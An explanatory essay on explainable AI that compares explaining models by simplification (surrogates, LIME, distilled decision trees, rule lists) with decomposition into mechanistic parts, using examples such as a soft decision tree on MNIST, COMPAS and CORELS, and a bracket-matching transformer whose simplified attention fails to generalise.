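# Explaining a Model's Decisions: Dividing It into Understandable Parts or Simplifying It

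## Two ways to explain a model: simplify it or divide it into parts

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. These models help approve loans, estimate the risk of heart disease and write text, but often even their builders do not know why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Some study a simpler substitute for the model. Others divide the whole model into parts that a person can understand one at a time. They disagree about whether a simpler substitute can explain a model at all, or whether explanation requires dividing the model into parts.

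### What a model is

A model is a function: a fixed rule that takes inputs and returns an output. Each input variable is one item of information, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The output may be a risk, a price or the next word of a text. One of the simplest kinds is the linear model, which multiplies each input variable by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

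Here x₁ might be the floor area of a flat, β₁ the amount that each extra square metre adds, and y the estimated price. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of past examples.

A neural network repeats this kind of sum many times, in small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear model.

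Even a very small network is hard to understand. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) describes one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. It has 37 nodes and 336 weighted connections. There are 2³³⁶ possible groups of connections (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹) to search for one that performs its own function. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the wiring doesn't show where to start the search. In larger networks, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, concludes that people have no chance of following them.

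Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can know every weight exactly, repeat every calculation and alter any activation, and still not understand the network. They could always produce the full record of the calculation for one input. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accepts such a record as a valid explanation but rates it a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

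### Simplification and decomposition

Simplification explains a model with a less complex approximation, which leaves out some of what the model does. For example, "about £3 a day, and £5 in winter" simplifies a household's electricity bill. It is easy to remember and roughly right.

Decomposition explains a model by dividing it into parts that together make up the whole model. For the same bill, the parts that add up to the exact total are the standing charge, the daytime units times their price, the night-time units times theirs, and the tax.

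Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list "explanations by simplification" among the field's standard techniques. In this technique, as they describe it, the researcher uses the trained system to build a simpler one that behaves as similarly as possible. A simple model that is fitted to the complex model's outputs and interpreted in its place is called a surrogate. Decomposition divides either a model's output or its internal machinery into parts. Functional decomposition writes the output as a sum of terms, each depending on only some of the input variables. Modular decomposition divides the machinery into parts with distinct jobs, like the engine, gearbox and brakes of a car.

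Explaining a model by its parts also requires explaining how the parts combine. Suppose, as Merry and colleagues do, that one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. The two variables might also interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) likewise require that people be able to describe each part individually and that the parts compose to the whole.

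It is not obvious how to divide a neural network into parts. The natural candidates are single units or layers, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that these often do not correspond to what the network represents, and that some representations may span several layers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that represent something recognisable, and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. How best to find them is still a core open problem, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025).

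### Running a model in one's head, or reading its parts

Much of the field's vocabulary for these two approaches comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, meaning they can take the inputs and weights and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

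A model can have understandable parts without being understandable as a whole, usually because it is too big. Merry and colleagues compare a linear model with five input variables to one with 10,000. In both, each weight is how much the output changes when its variable goes up by one. A person can picture five such effects together but not 10,000, and knowing that they add up does not help anyone see why a particular prediction came out high. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of a textbook, sets a stricter limit of a handful of weights, roughly what short-term memory holds. It suggests that probably nobody can really picture a linear model with even five variables.

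Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, have the same problem. A tree that is twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, although each prediction takes only twenty answers. Lipton noted this difference and concluded that neither trees nor linear models are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still tend to label whole families of models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable, but by Lipton's argument only small trees can safely be called simulatable.

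Grouping a model's variables can make a large model easier to understand. About a third of New Zealand's primary-care practices use a model called PREDICT to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 12 input variables and three interactions. Merry and colleagues first explained each variable separately; an extra year of age, for instance, raises the risk by roughly 7 to 8 percent. They then gathered the variables into four clusters, such as demographics and biomarkers, and finally explained how the clusters combine. This worked because the variables fall into groups that a doctor would recognise, which may not be true of ten thousand automatically generated variables.

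Readable parts can also mislead. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a house-price model with a negative weight for the number of rooms. The weight looks absurd on its own because it only has meaning alongside the other weights. The model already counts floor area, and for a given area, more rooms means smaller rooms, while buyers may prefer bigger ones.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat every simulatable model as decomposable. That seems slightly too strong under Lipton's definitions, because a person could easily compute a formula with two anonymous inputs by hand without knowing what either input stands for.

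### Three yardsticks

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If a simple rule and a loan model give the same decision on 950 of 1,000 past applications, the rule's fidelity on those applications is 95 percent.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the model actually uses, which high fidelity does not guarantee. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order, so the sorted list is not enough to identify the one used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more exact test, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer over a stated range of inputs.

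Olah also built a small example in which a replacement reproduces a model's outputs through a different mechanism. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two units per number. He then trained a transcoder, a replacement layer that has to reproduce the original's outputs with few active units, and made one particular list recur in about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a special unit that responded to that list and produced the answer for it, which nothing in the original does. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and the model is a toy, but he worries more generally that a different mechanism that gives the right answers on familiar data may give different answers elsewhere. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related fault in another toy model, where the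 replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs may never expose such a difference. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore requires a further test, in which the tester changes an internal variable in the explanation, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two still agree. The result can depend on how severe the changes are, so a claim that the two agree must also state the severity.

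Scope is the range of inputs and behaviours for which an explanation holds. An explanation may cover the whole model, some parts of it or a single prediction. A narrow scope often makes it easier for an explanation to be faithful. The price of a flat may not rise in a straight line with its size, but *Scope of Interpretability* observes that a straight line may be accurate enough for flats between 90 and 110 square metres.

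The hard cases for scope are out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from those used to build the model or the explanation. When the family buys an electric car, "about £3 a day" no longer describes its electricity costs, but the itemised bill still does. That bill relies on a tariff that the electricity company publishes. Neural networks have no published equivalent, so researchers have to discover the parts and may get them wrong.

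The remaining criterion is usefulness for human oversight, meaning people's ability to notice, predict, contest and correct what a model does. Lipton argued that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it gives clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and some way to change the decision if those claims are false. Usefulness also depends heavily on who is asking. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, but concede that their framework does not determine whether a valid explanation is useful to, for example, a patient choosing a treatment.

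An explanation can do well by one measure and badly by another. The full record of a network's calculation for one input is perfectly faithful for that input but almost useless to an overseer. Conversely, Lipton imagines a diagnostic model that presents similar past cases in support of its diagnosis. A doctor may learn something from those cases without learning how the model works.

### The claim in three strengths

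The claim that explaining a model requires dividing it into parts has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and readers can easily mistake support for a weaker version for support for a stronger one.

**The strong view is that there is no explanation without decomposition.** On this view, a simplification describes what a model does but doesn't explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this view when they treat knowledge of a network's internal mechanisms as necessary for understanding its behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues argue that an explanation can match a model's mechanisms only by decomposing the model into meaningful components. Their argument leads to the strong view only if we also assume that an explanation must match the model's mechanisms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would not accept that assumption, because they count any means of reducing a model's complexity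 or simplifying its outputs as a contribution to explanation.

**A middle position is that people need decomposition only to predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of input, or to correct that behaviour.** For familiar inputs, a high-fidelity simplification would be enough. Olah's worry about unfamiliar data supports this position. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also supports it, since it proposes decomposing networks to explain how they generalise to inputs that were not in their training data. It also seems plausible that someone who wants to repair one fault without disturbing everything else has to know where the fault is.

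**The weak claim is that decomposition is one useful means among several.** *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends studying behaviour alongside mechanisms, because studying behaviour turns up new things to explain and helps researchers guess at the mechanisms behind them. Merry and colleagues focus on parts, but they explicitly say that their criterion is sufficient for explainability, not necessary.

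A single simplification that gave people real understanding of a model would refute the strong claim, but the two sides may disagree about what real understanding is, and no experiment will settle that. The middle claim is easier to test. It is false if people given a simplification can predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of input, and repair its faults, as well as people given a decomposition. The weak claim is the most likely to be true but the least informative, since an overseer can't use it to decide when a decomposition is worth the effort.

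### How the two approaches mix

Most explanations both divide a model into parts and simplify it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of the steps a language model takes to arrive at its next word, with features as nodes and their influences as links. The full graphs are too large to view, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers usually trim a decomposition that has too many parts to read, and this is a form of simplification because it leaves out some of what the model does.

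*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that focuses on a subset of the network's computation and replaces its activations with simpler, higher-level features. A decomposition that leaves out part of the computation therefore needs to be checked for fidelity to the model, just as a surrogate does.

Simplification also uses decomposition. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that people interpret a surrogate by analysing its components. For example, someone who replaces a network with a small decision tree then reads the tree branch by branch. Those branches need not correspond to anything inside the network.

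## A decision tree that imitates a neural network

A decision tree trained to copy a neural network is a clear example of simplification. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built one at Google Brain because they had given up on interpreting the network itself. The effect of a unit in a middle layer depends on the other units in that layer, so its role is hard to understand in isolation. A network also relies on many weak regularities in its training data, and nothing inside it separates the real ones from accidents of the sample. A tree, by contrast, reaches an answer in few enough steps for a person to follow.

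### Training the tree

Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. An ordinary decision tree asks about one input variable at a time, such as whether a certain pixel is dark, and a single pixel reveals little about which digit is in the picture. Frosst and Hinton's tree uses the whole image at every branching point. It takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, as a linear model would, and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

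p = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x is the image, w is the set of weights (called a filter, which people can display as a picture) and b is a constant. The function σ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how abruptly that value changes from 0 to 1. The tree is "soft" because its branches have probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Each route ends in a leaf that holds ten fixed probabilities, one for each digit. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because, after training, a leaf gives the same answer for every image.

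The researchers first train the network on labelled digits in the usual way. They then run it on the training images and record the probability it gives each digit. The label on a badly written 3 is only "3", but the network might put the chance of a 3 at 85 percent and of an 8 at 12 percent, which gives the tree more to learn from. They blend these probabilities with the true labels to make targets. They then set the tree's depth and adjust all its filters and leaves together, in many small steps, so that the leaves an image is likely to reach give probabilities closer to that image's target. This way of passing what one model has learned to another is called distillation.

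Without a further correction, the tree tended to get stuck, with some branching points sending nearly all images down one side. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits and halved it at each level down, because uneven splits may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree.

To classify a new image, the tree uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree. When a tree eight levels deep uses a single leaf, the explanation includes only eight filters.

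### What the imitation gained and lost

The network classified 99.21 percent of the test images correctly. A tree of depth 8 trained only on the labels reached 94.45 percent at best, and the tree that imitated the network reached 96.76 percent. Imitation closed about half the gap, but the readable tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. The method helped less on a dataset of capital letters described by simple measurements, where imitating a group of networks that scored 95.9 percent raised a tree's accuracy from 78 to 81 percent, closing about a sixth of the gap.

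Some of the branches are easy to interpret. In a smaller digit tree, one branching point had only 3s and 8s left to separate, and its filter responded to ink in the two places where a stroke would close a 3 into an 8. On positions from the game Connect Four, the first filter separated games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre. The full digit tree is harder to interpret. It has eight levels of branching and 255 filters, each with a weight for every one of 784 pixels. A person can look at the eight filters on one route, but nobody would work through the sums by hand, so the tree is not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

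Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree and the network agree, but the two accuracies set limits. If the network is wrong on 79 images in 10,000 and the tree on 324, they must differ on at least 245 (324 − 79) and can differ on at most 403 (324 + 79). The tree's fidelity to the network is therefore between 95.97 and 97.55 percent. This high fidelity is not evidence of a shared mechanism, and Frosst and Hinton themselves write that the tree "works in a completely different way". They used the tree to replace the network rather than to explain it, and accepted more mistakes in return for decisions they could trace. Used this way, the tree is a faithful explanation of its own decisions and doesn't need to explain the network's.

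### What surrogates are for now

The soft decision tree is now mainly of historical interest. People still extract trees from larger models, but much of the work on surrogates in 2025 and 2026 is about speed. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) surveys surrogates used as fast stand-ins for engineering simulations, such as fluid-flow computations, that are too slow to run thousands of times. It explicitly distinguishes these from the simple, readable substitutes used in explainable AI. The stand-ins may themselves be opaque. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists neural networks and large collections of trees among the common choices, and engineers who use these need methods to explain the surrogate.

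Surrogates of this sort now exist for language models too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), researchers tested whether a small fitted model could replace the 1,700 language model calls needed to simulate 17 agents over 100 steps. The small model used numbers describing the other agents to predict whether an agent would hold back, stay or advance. One version was right about symmetrical arrangements, but in some group situations it predicted staying where the language model acted. The researchers found the error by comparing the two, revised the surrogate and tested it on 44 new runs.

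People usually build a surrogate from the network's outputs alone. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a way to turn a network into a decision tree faster by also using structure inside the network. Looking inside a network can therefore help even someone who only wants to simplify it.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate meant for people has to be simple enough to read and match the model closely enough to be worth reading. It should also apply to more than one case. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call these properties complexity, fidelity and coverage, and show how they trade off against one another. Coverage is the region of inputs the surrogate is meant to describe, which is one part of an explanation's scope.

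A loan model's boundary between "approve" and "refuse" may curve back and forth. A tree with two or three questions can draw only a crude, boxy version of it. A tree with more questions can follow the curve more closely, but is harder to read. Raising fidelity without adding questions requires narrowing the region the tree covers, as with the straight line that was accurate enough for flats of similar size.

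LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, relies on this. To explain one refused loan, it generates many copies of the application with small changes, such as slightly more income or slightly less debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They might show that debt counted heavily against this applicant and income slightly in favour. The weights hold only for very similar applications, so another applicant needs a new fit, which was one of Frosst and Hinton's complaints about the method.

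It is not obvious how wide the neighbourhood should be. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose one input, and fitted simple linear surrogates within circles of different sizes around it. Fidelity generally rose as the circle shrank, but the explanation also changed: the first variable had a positive weight in the widest circle and a negative weight in the smaller ones. For a loan applicant, such a change would turn "more of this would help you" into "more of this would hurt you" because of a setting the applicant never sees. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend examining a range of sizes instead of trusting one.

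Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that an explanation of the whole model that is simple enough to understand is unlikely to be faithful on every input, while a local one leaves people guessing whether it also applies to a similar case. They compromise by using one small tree for each of several regions that people already recognise, such as patients who have had surgery and patients who have not. During training, they penalise the network if imitating it takes trees that are too deep, and they concentrate the penalty on the regions that need the deepest trees. They report simpler explanations with no loss of accuracy, but the method does not help someone who has to explain a network that already exists.

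### A surrogate with 90 percent fidelity that explains no refusal

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications and refuses 100 of them. A surrogate that ignores the application and always returns "approve" agrees with the model on 900, so its fidelity is 90 percent even though it explains none of the refusals.

Suppose another surrogate has only one rule, to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income. It matches 80 of the model's 100 refusals but also refuses 120 people the model approved.

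| Surrogate | Agreement on 900 approvals | Agreement on 100 refusals | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Refuse if debts exceed half of income | 780 | 80 | 86% |

The debt rule scores worse overall, but it is the only one of the two surrogates that could help explain a refusal to an applicant. The overall score counts every decision equally, so it mostly reflects how well a surrogate matches the common decision, while the people who ask for explanations are mostly those who got the rare one. Poyiadzi and colleagues report fidelity separately for each of the model's two answers, which would show that the surrogate that always answers "approve" matches none of the refusals.

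A fidelity figure should also be compared with the score from always giving the same answer. If the bank refused only 10 applications in 1,000, always answering "approve" would score 99 percent. This is less of a problem for Frosst and Hinton's tree, because the ten digits are about equally common and a constant answer would score about 10 percent. Even with a score of 96 or 97 percent, the tree could still fail to recognise some particular way of writing a 7 that the network recognises.

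### Rudin's objection

Reporting fidelity for each outcome is a better measure, but some critics object even to surrogates that score well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the bank could replace the model with any surrogate that always matched it, and that if the surrogate is sometimes wrong, nobody knows which of its explanations to believe. At 90 percent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

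Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score, used in American bail and parole decisions, that estimates whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that used race might reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS computes them. She would call such a model a summary of predictions, not an explanation. That seems right about the mechanism, but the summary may be what a defendant or regulator worried about unequal outcomes needs to know.

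The dilemma is weaker than it first appears. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case. If the bank's model refuses an applicant whom the surrogate approves, the bank can discard the surrogate's explanation for that applicant. An applicant who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether theirs is among the tenth of cases the surrogate gets wrong, but the bank or an auditor can. The other half of the dilemma, that an accurate surrogate could replace the model, applies mainly to global surrogates. A local surrogate can be right about every application similar to one person's and still be unable to replace the model, because it does not cover other applications. The more serious problem is that a surrogate can reach the same decisions as the model for different reasons, which comparing outputs case by case does not reveal.

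Rudin's alternative is to use a simple model from the start. From data on Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a complete model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and on the same data the two made both kinds of error at similar rates. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

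share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but here it took less than a minute.

Rudin also expects such models to exist because a limited set of data usually allows many different models that predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if they are numerous and varied, at least one of them is probably simple. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but an interpretable model won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data.

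Her case is strongest where the inputs already have a clear meaning, such as age, debts and past offences. She argues that it also applies to images, citing networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as the originals. Frosst and Hinton's results are less encouraging. Their tree made four times as many mistakes as the neural network on digits, and its accuracy on letters was almost 15 percentage points lower. People who need the larger model's accuracy still have to explain that model.

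### The reply from idealised science

Several philosophers of science argue that a false explanation can still be useful. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats the gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but the law is still a standard explanation of how gases behave. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation.

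Will Fleisher applied the idea to surrogates in 2022. As Sullivan reports in *SIDEs* (2024), he holds that methods such as LIME do what good idealisations do: they simplify, mark which factors make a difference, and pick out one causal pattern among many. Rudin's objection assumes that a surrogate cannot give much understanding if it computes something different from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher grants that surrogates have both faults, but the gas law has them too. It misdescribes what the particles do and gives wrong answers in some conditions, yet students who learn it understand gases better. So these faults alone do not rule out understanding.

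In the loan case, LIME might give length of employment a weight of zero. The model probably uses it a little, so the zero is false. But if no modest change in length of employment would alter the decision, the applicant can correctly conclude from the zero that they should focus on other factors. LIME's inventors also gave the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The linear surrogate that exposed this worked nothing like the classifier internally, yet anyone who saw the snow highlighted could predict that the classifier would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. This suggests that people can predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs without a decomposition, at least when the fault is this crude.

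Fleisher defends surrogates in principle. He accepts that different techniques often disagree about which variables mattered most for the same decision, and that successful surrogates may still be rare.

*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) extends the defence to global surrogates small enough for non-experts, comparing them to the toy models that scientists use for teaching and exploration. One example is a small tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that sorted patients into high and low risk of type II diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but in a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. For Páez, understanding a model means being able to use it and to work out what it would do if things were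 different, so the surrogate need not resemble the model's internal structure.

Unlike Fleisher, Páez does not think that surrogates are idealisations of the usual kinds. Scientists expect to remove some idealisations once they can handle the full calculation. They cannot improve a surrogate this way, because restoring all the detail would turn it back into the original model. This is close to Rudin's dilemma, but Páez sees no harm in it. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Surrogates do not do this either, because one model usually has many equally accurate surrogates that use different variables. Páez therefore argues that a surrogate's value depends on its use. It must approximate the model reasonably well, and tests with users must show that people understand it. Such tests are uncommon. In a survey he cites of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations,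 which describe a change that would have reversed a decision, only 36 papers included a user study.

Páez and Fleisher also disagree about LIME. Páez considers local methods too fragile to use on their own, because nearly identical inputs can receive quite different explanations. He also argues that people need a global picture of the model before they can make sense of a local explanation.

A model can have many different surrogates, which is awkward for Páez's own position. Two trees might match the diabetes model equally well and be equally easy to read, while one directs a patient's attention to cholesterol and the other to something merely correlated with it. Both would meet his conditions. If researchers mark the answers in a user study against the tree, they test only whether people can use the tree. To test whether people understand the forest, they would have to mark the answers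 against the forest's outputs, including for patients on whom the tree and the forest disagree.

### Which distortions are legitimate

Sullivan agrees that falsehood itself is not the problem, and asks how to tell a good distortion from a bad one. She compares the gas law with a nitrogen pollution model from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but that nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later removed. The gas law leaves out something that hardly affects the answer under the conditions where people use it, whereas the nitrogen model distorted the comparison between farms and roads, which was what people were arguing about.

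Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, evaluates an explanation in stages. The evaluator identifies the explanation's purpose and what type of idealisation it is, checks whether it passes tests suited to that type, and then checks whether the people who receive it know its limits. Sullivan assesses LIME and a related method, SHAP, by a strict standard that allows an idealisation to distort only what makes no difference. She proposes several ways to test this. A mapping test requires the surrogate and the model to give the same output for every input. An elimination test removes the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the model's decision to stay the same. In a looser version of either test, it is enough to pass with a probability above some threshold.

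Whether the constant "approve" passes depends on the test. It fails the strict mapping test but passes the looser version if the threshold is 85 percent. It cannot pass the elimination test. It treats every variable as irrelevant, so the test blanks out the whole application. The bank's model would then have to give everyone the same answer, which would change at least 100 of its decisions.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods fail. In an experiment she cites, the best surrogate method only approached 85 percent agreement with its model, and LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that had run the elimination test, so she inferred that part of her conclusion from other weaknesses. Small changes to an input can greatly alter these explanations, and surrogates can be built to hide the variable that mattered most. Counterfactual explanations have a different problem, because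 they often serve as both advice and explanation. "With £1,000 less debt you would have qualified" may be sound advice and still hide the fact that something the applicant cannot change mattered most in the decision.

As a remedy, she considers using several surrogates together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds and learn something from each. Nobody has yet worked out how to weigh surrogates that conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so the approach may suit engineers checking a model better than members of the public.

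### Knowing where the surrogate breaks down

In Sullivan's account, the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises. They know that it works at low pressure and high temperature, and they switch to another equation at high pressure. They can also use the theory of how particles behave to derive a more exact equation with a series of correction terms, and see that these terms become vanishingly small under the right conditions. They can therefore estimate the law's error before they rely on it.

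LIME's linear models come with no guide to where they are accurate. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, so a linear surrogate can be exactly right about one application and wrong about a similar one across a crease. Neither the surrogate's weights nor its average fidelity shows where the crease is. Using a surrogate without knowing its limits is like applying the ideal gas law without being able to measure the pressure, and so being unable to tell whether the law is accurate.

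A defender of decomposition could also argue that the gas law is a poor example for the other side, because physicists rely on a theory of the particles to explain why the law works and why it fails at high pressure. On this view, we can trust the simplification because we understand the parts. History only partly supports this argument. Boyle's law, the simpler relation between pressure and volume, dates from the 1660s. People used it to explain how gases behave for some two centuries before statistical mechanics was developed, and they could find its limits by measurement.

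People who use surrogates can take measurements too, and they have one advantage over physicists in that they can run the model as often as they like. A model that takes 12 yes-or-no answers has 4,096 possible inputs, and a laptop can compare the model with its surrogate on all of them. This would show every input on which the two disagree, so people would know which explanations to discard, and the comparison with the gas law would hold. It would then be hard to deny that they understood something about the model, even though nobody had divided it into parts, unless one also denied that Boyle's contemporaries understood anything about gases.

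The digit network has far too many possible inputs for this kind of checking. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images. Researchers can still explore outwards from a known input, as Poyiadzi and colleagues did with their circles, or compare a surrogate with the original in new situations, as in the simulation of 17 agents. But they have to choose which inputs to try, so their results cover only the kinds of input they thought of.

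## A bracket-matching transformer after simplification

A simplification that matches a model on familiar inputs may not match it on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using a network small enough to control fully. They simplified how one component worked, kept the rest of the network, and compared the simplified and original versions on both kinds of input. Frosst and Hinton's tree, by contrast, replaced a whole network.

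### The task and the network

The network read strings of brackets and predicted what came next. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After `([]{`, for example, the network may open another bracket or close the curly one, but not the round one yet. To choose the right closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back. A random guess among the 20 types would be right 5 percent of the time.

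The researchers trained the network on 200,000 of these strings. A string's structure is its pattern of openings and closings, regardless of bracket type, so `([])` and `{<>}` have the same structure. They then tested the network on three sets of strings, all with the same correct rule. The first contained structures that appeared in training, the second contained new structures, and the third nested the brackets more deeply than any training string did.

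The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers. Transformers rely on attention, which lets each position in a string collect information from earlier positions. The network computes a list of numbers called a query (q) for the current position and another called a key (k) for each position it can look at. It then gives position i the weight

exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

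where q·kᵢ is large if the query and the key match well. The weights add up to 1, and the network takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Two layers are enough for this task in principle. The first can work out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second can look for the latest opening bracket at the right depth.

### Three ways to simplify attention

Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention step in three ways and left the rest of the network alone.

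One method keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most. The researcher runs the network on sample strings, collects the queries and keys, and finds these directions using singular value decomposition. With four directions, each query or key is reduced to four numbers, which a person can plot and try to interpret.

Another method sorts the queries and keys into clusters and replaces each query or key with the centre of its cluster. Attention then works like a lookup table. With 16 query clusters and 16 key clusters, for example, the table has 256 scores, and a person could read them all.

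The last method gives the highest-scoring position an attention weight of 1 and all the others 0, so a person can say exactly which bracket the network attended to. This method isn't fitted to any data, whereas main directions and cluster centres depend on the strings used to find them.

In each case, the researchers put the simplified attention back into the network and measured how often the modified network made the same prediction as the original.

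### High agreement that does not carry over

Four directions were enough for nearly 100 percent agreement on familiar structures. Agreement fell on unseen structures, although neither the network nor the correct rule had changed. Someone who tested only familiar structures would have concluded that the four directions captured everything that mattered.

In most of the mismatches, the original network generalised well and the simplified one did not, so a person relying on the simplification would have underestimated the network and might have rejected a sound model. Single-item attention slightly overstated the network's ability on deeper nesting, which is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer. The overstatement may arise because the original spreads its attention over more brackets as the nesting deepens, while the simplified version puts all the weight on the best match. Single-item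 attention isn't fitted to any data, so finding the main directions or clusters from more varied examples can't fix every mismatch.

The researchers also trained transformers to complete Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified versions again matched the originals less well on the unfamiliar languages than on Java. The gap was smaller for some kinds of prediction than for others.

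One clear counterexample refutes the claim that high fidelity on familiar inputs guarantees high fidelity elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often fidelity drops or by how much. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. If several were simplified together, the errors might add up or partly cancel. A simplification can still support a correct prediction, as the surrogate that highlighted the snow behind the huskies did.

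### Why the main directions can mislead

The directions in which a network's activity varies most are not always the ones that matter most to its answers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about the same input. A weighted sum of the inputs could answer the easy question, while the hard one was highly non-linear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the easy question accounted for more than 50 percent of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5 percent.

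*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers simplified such a network by keeping only its main directions. With two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

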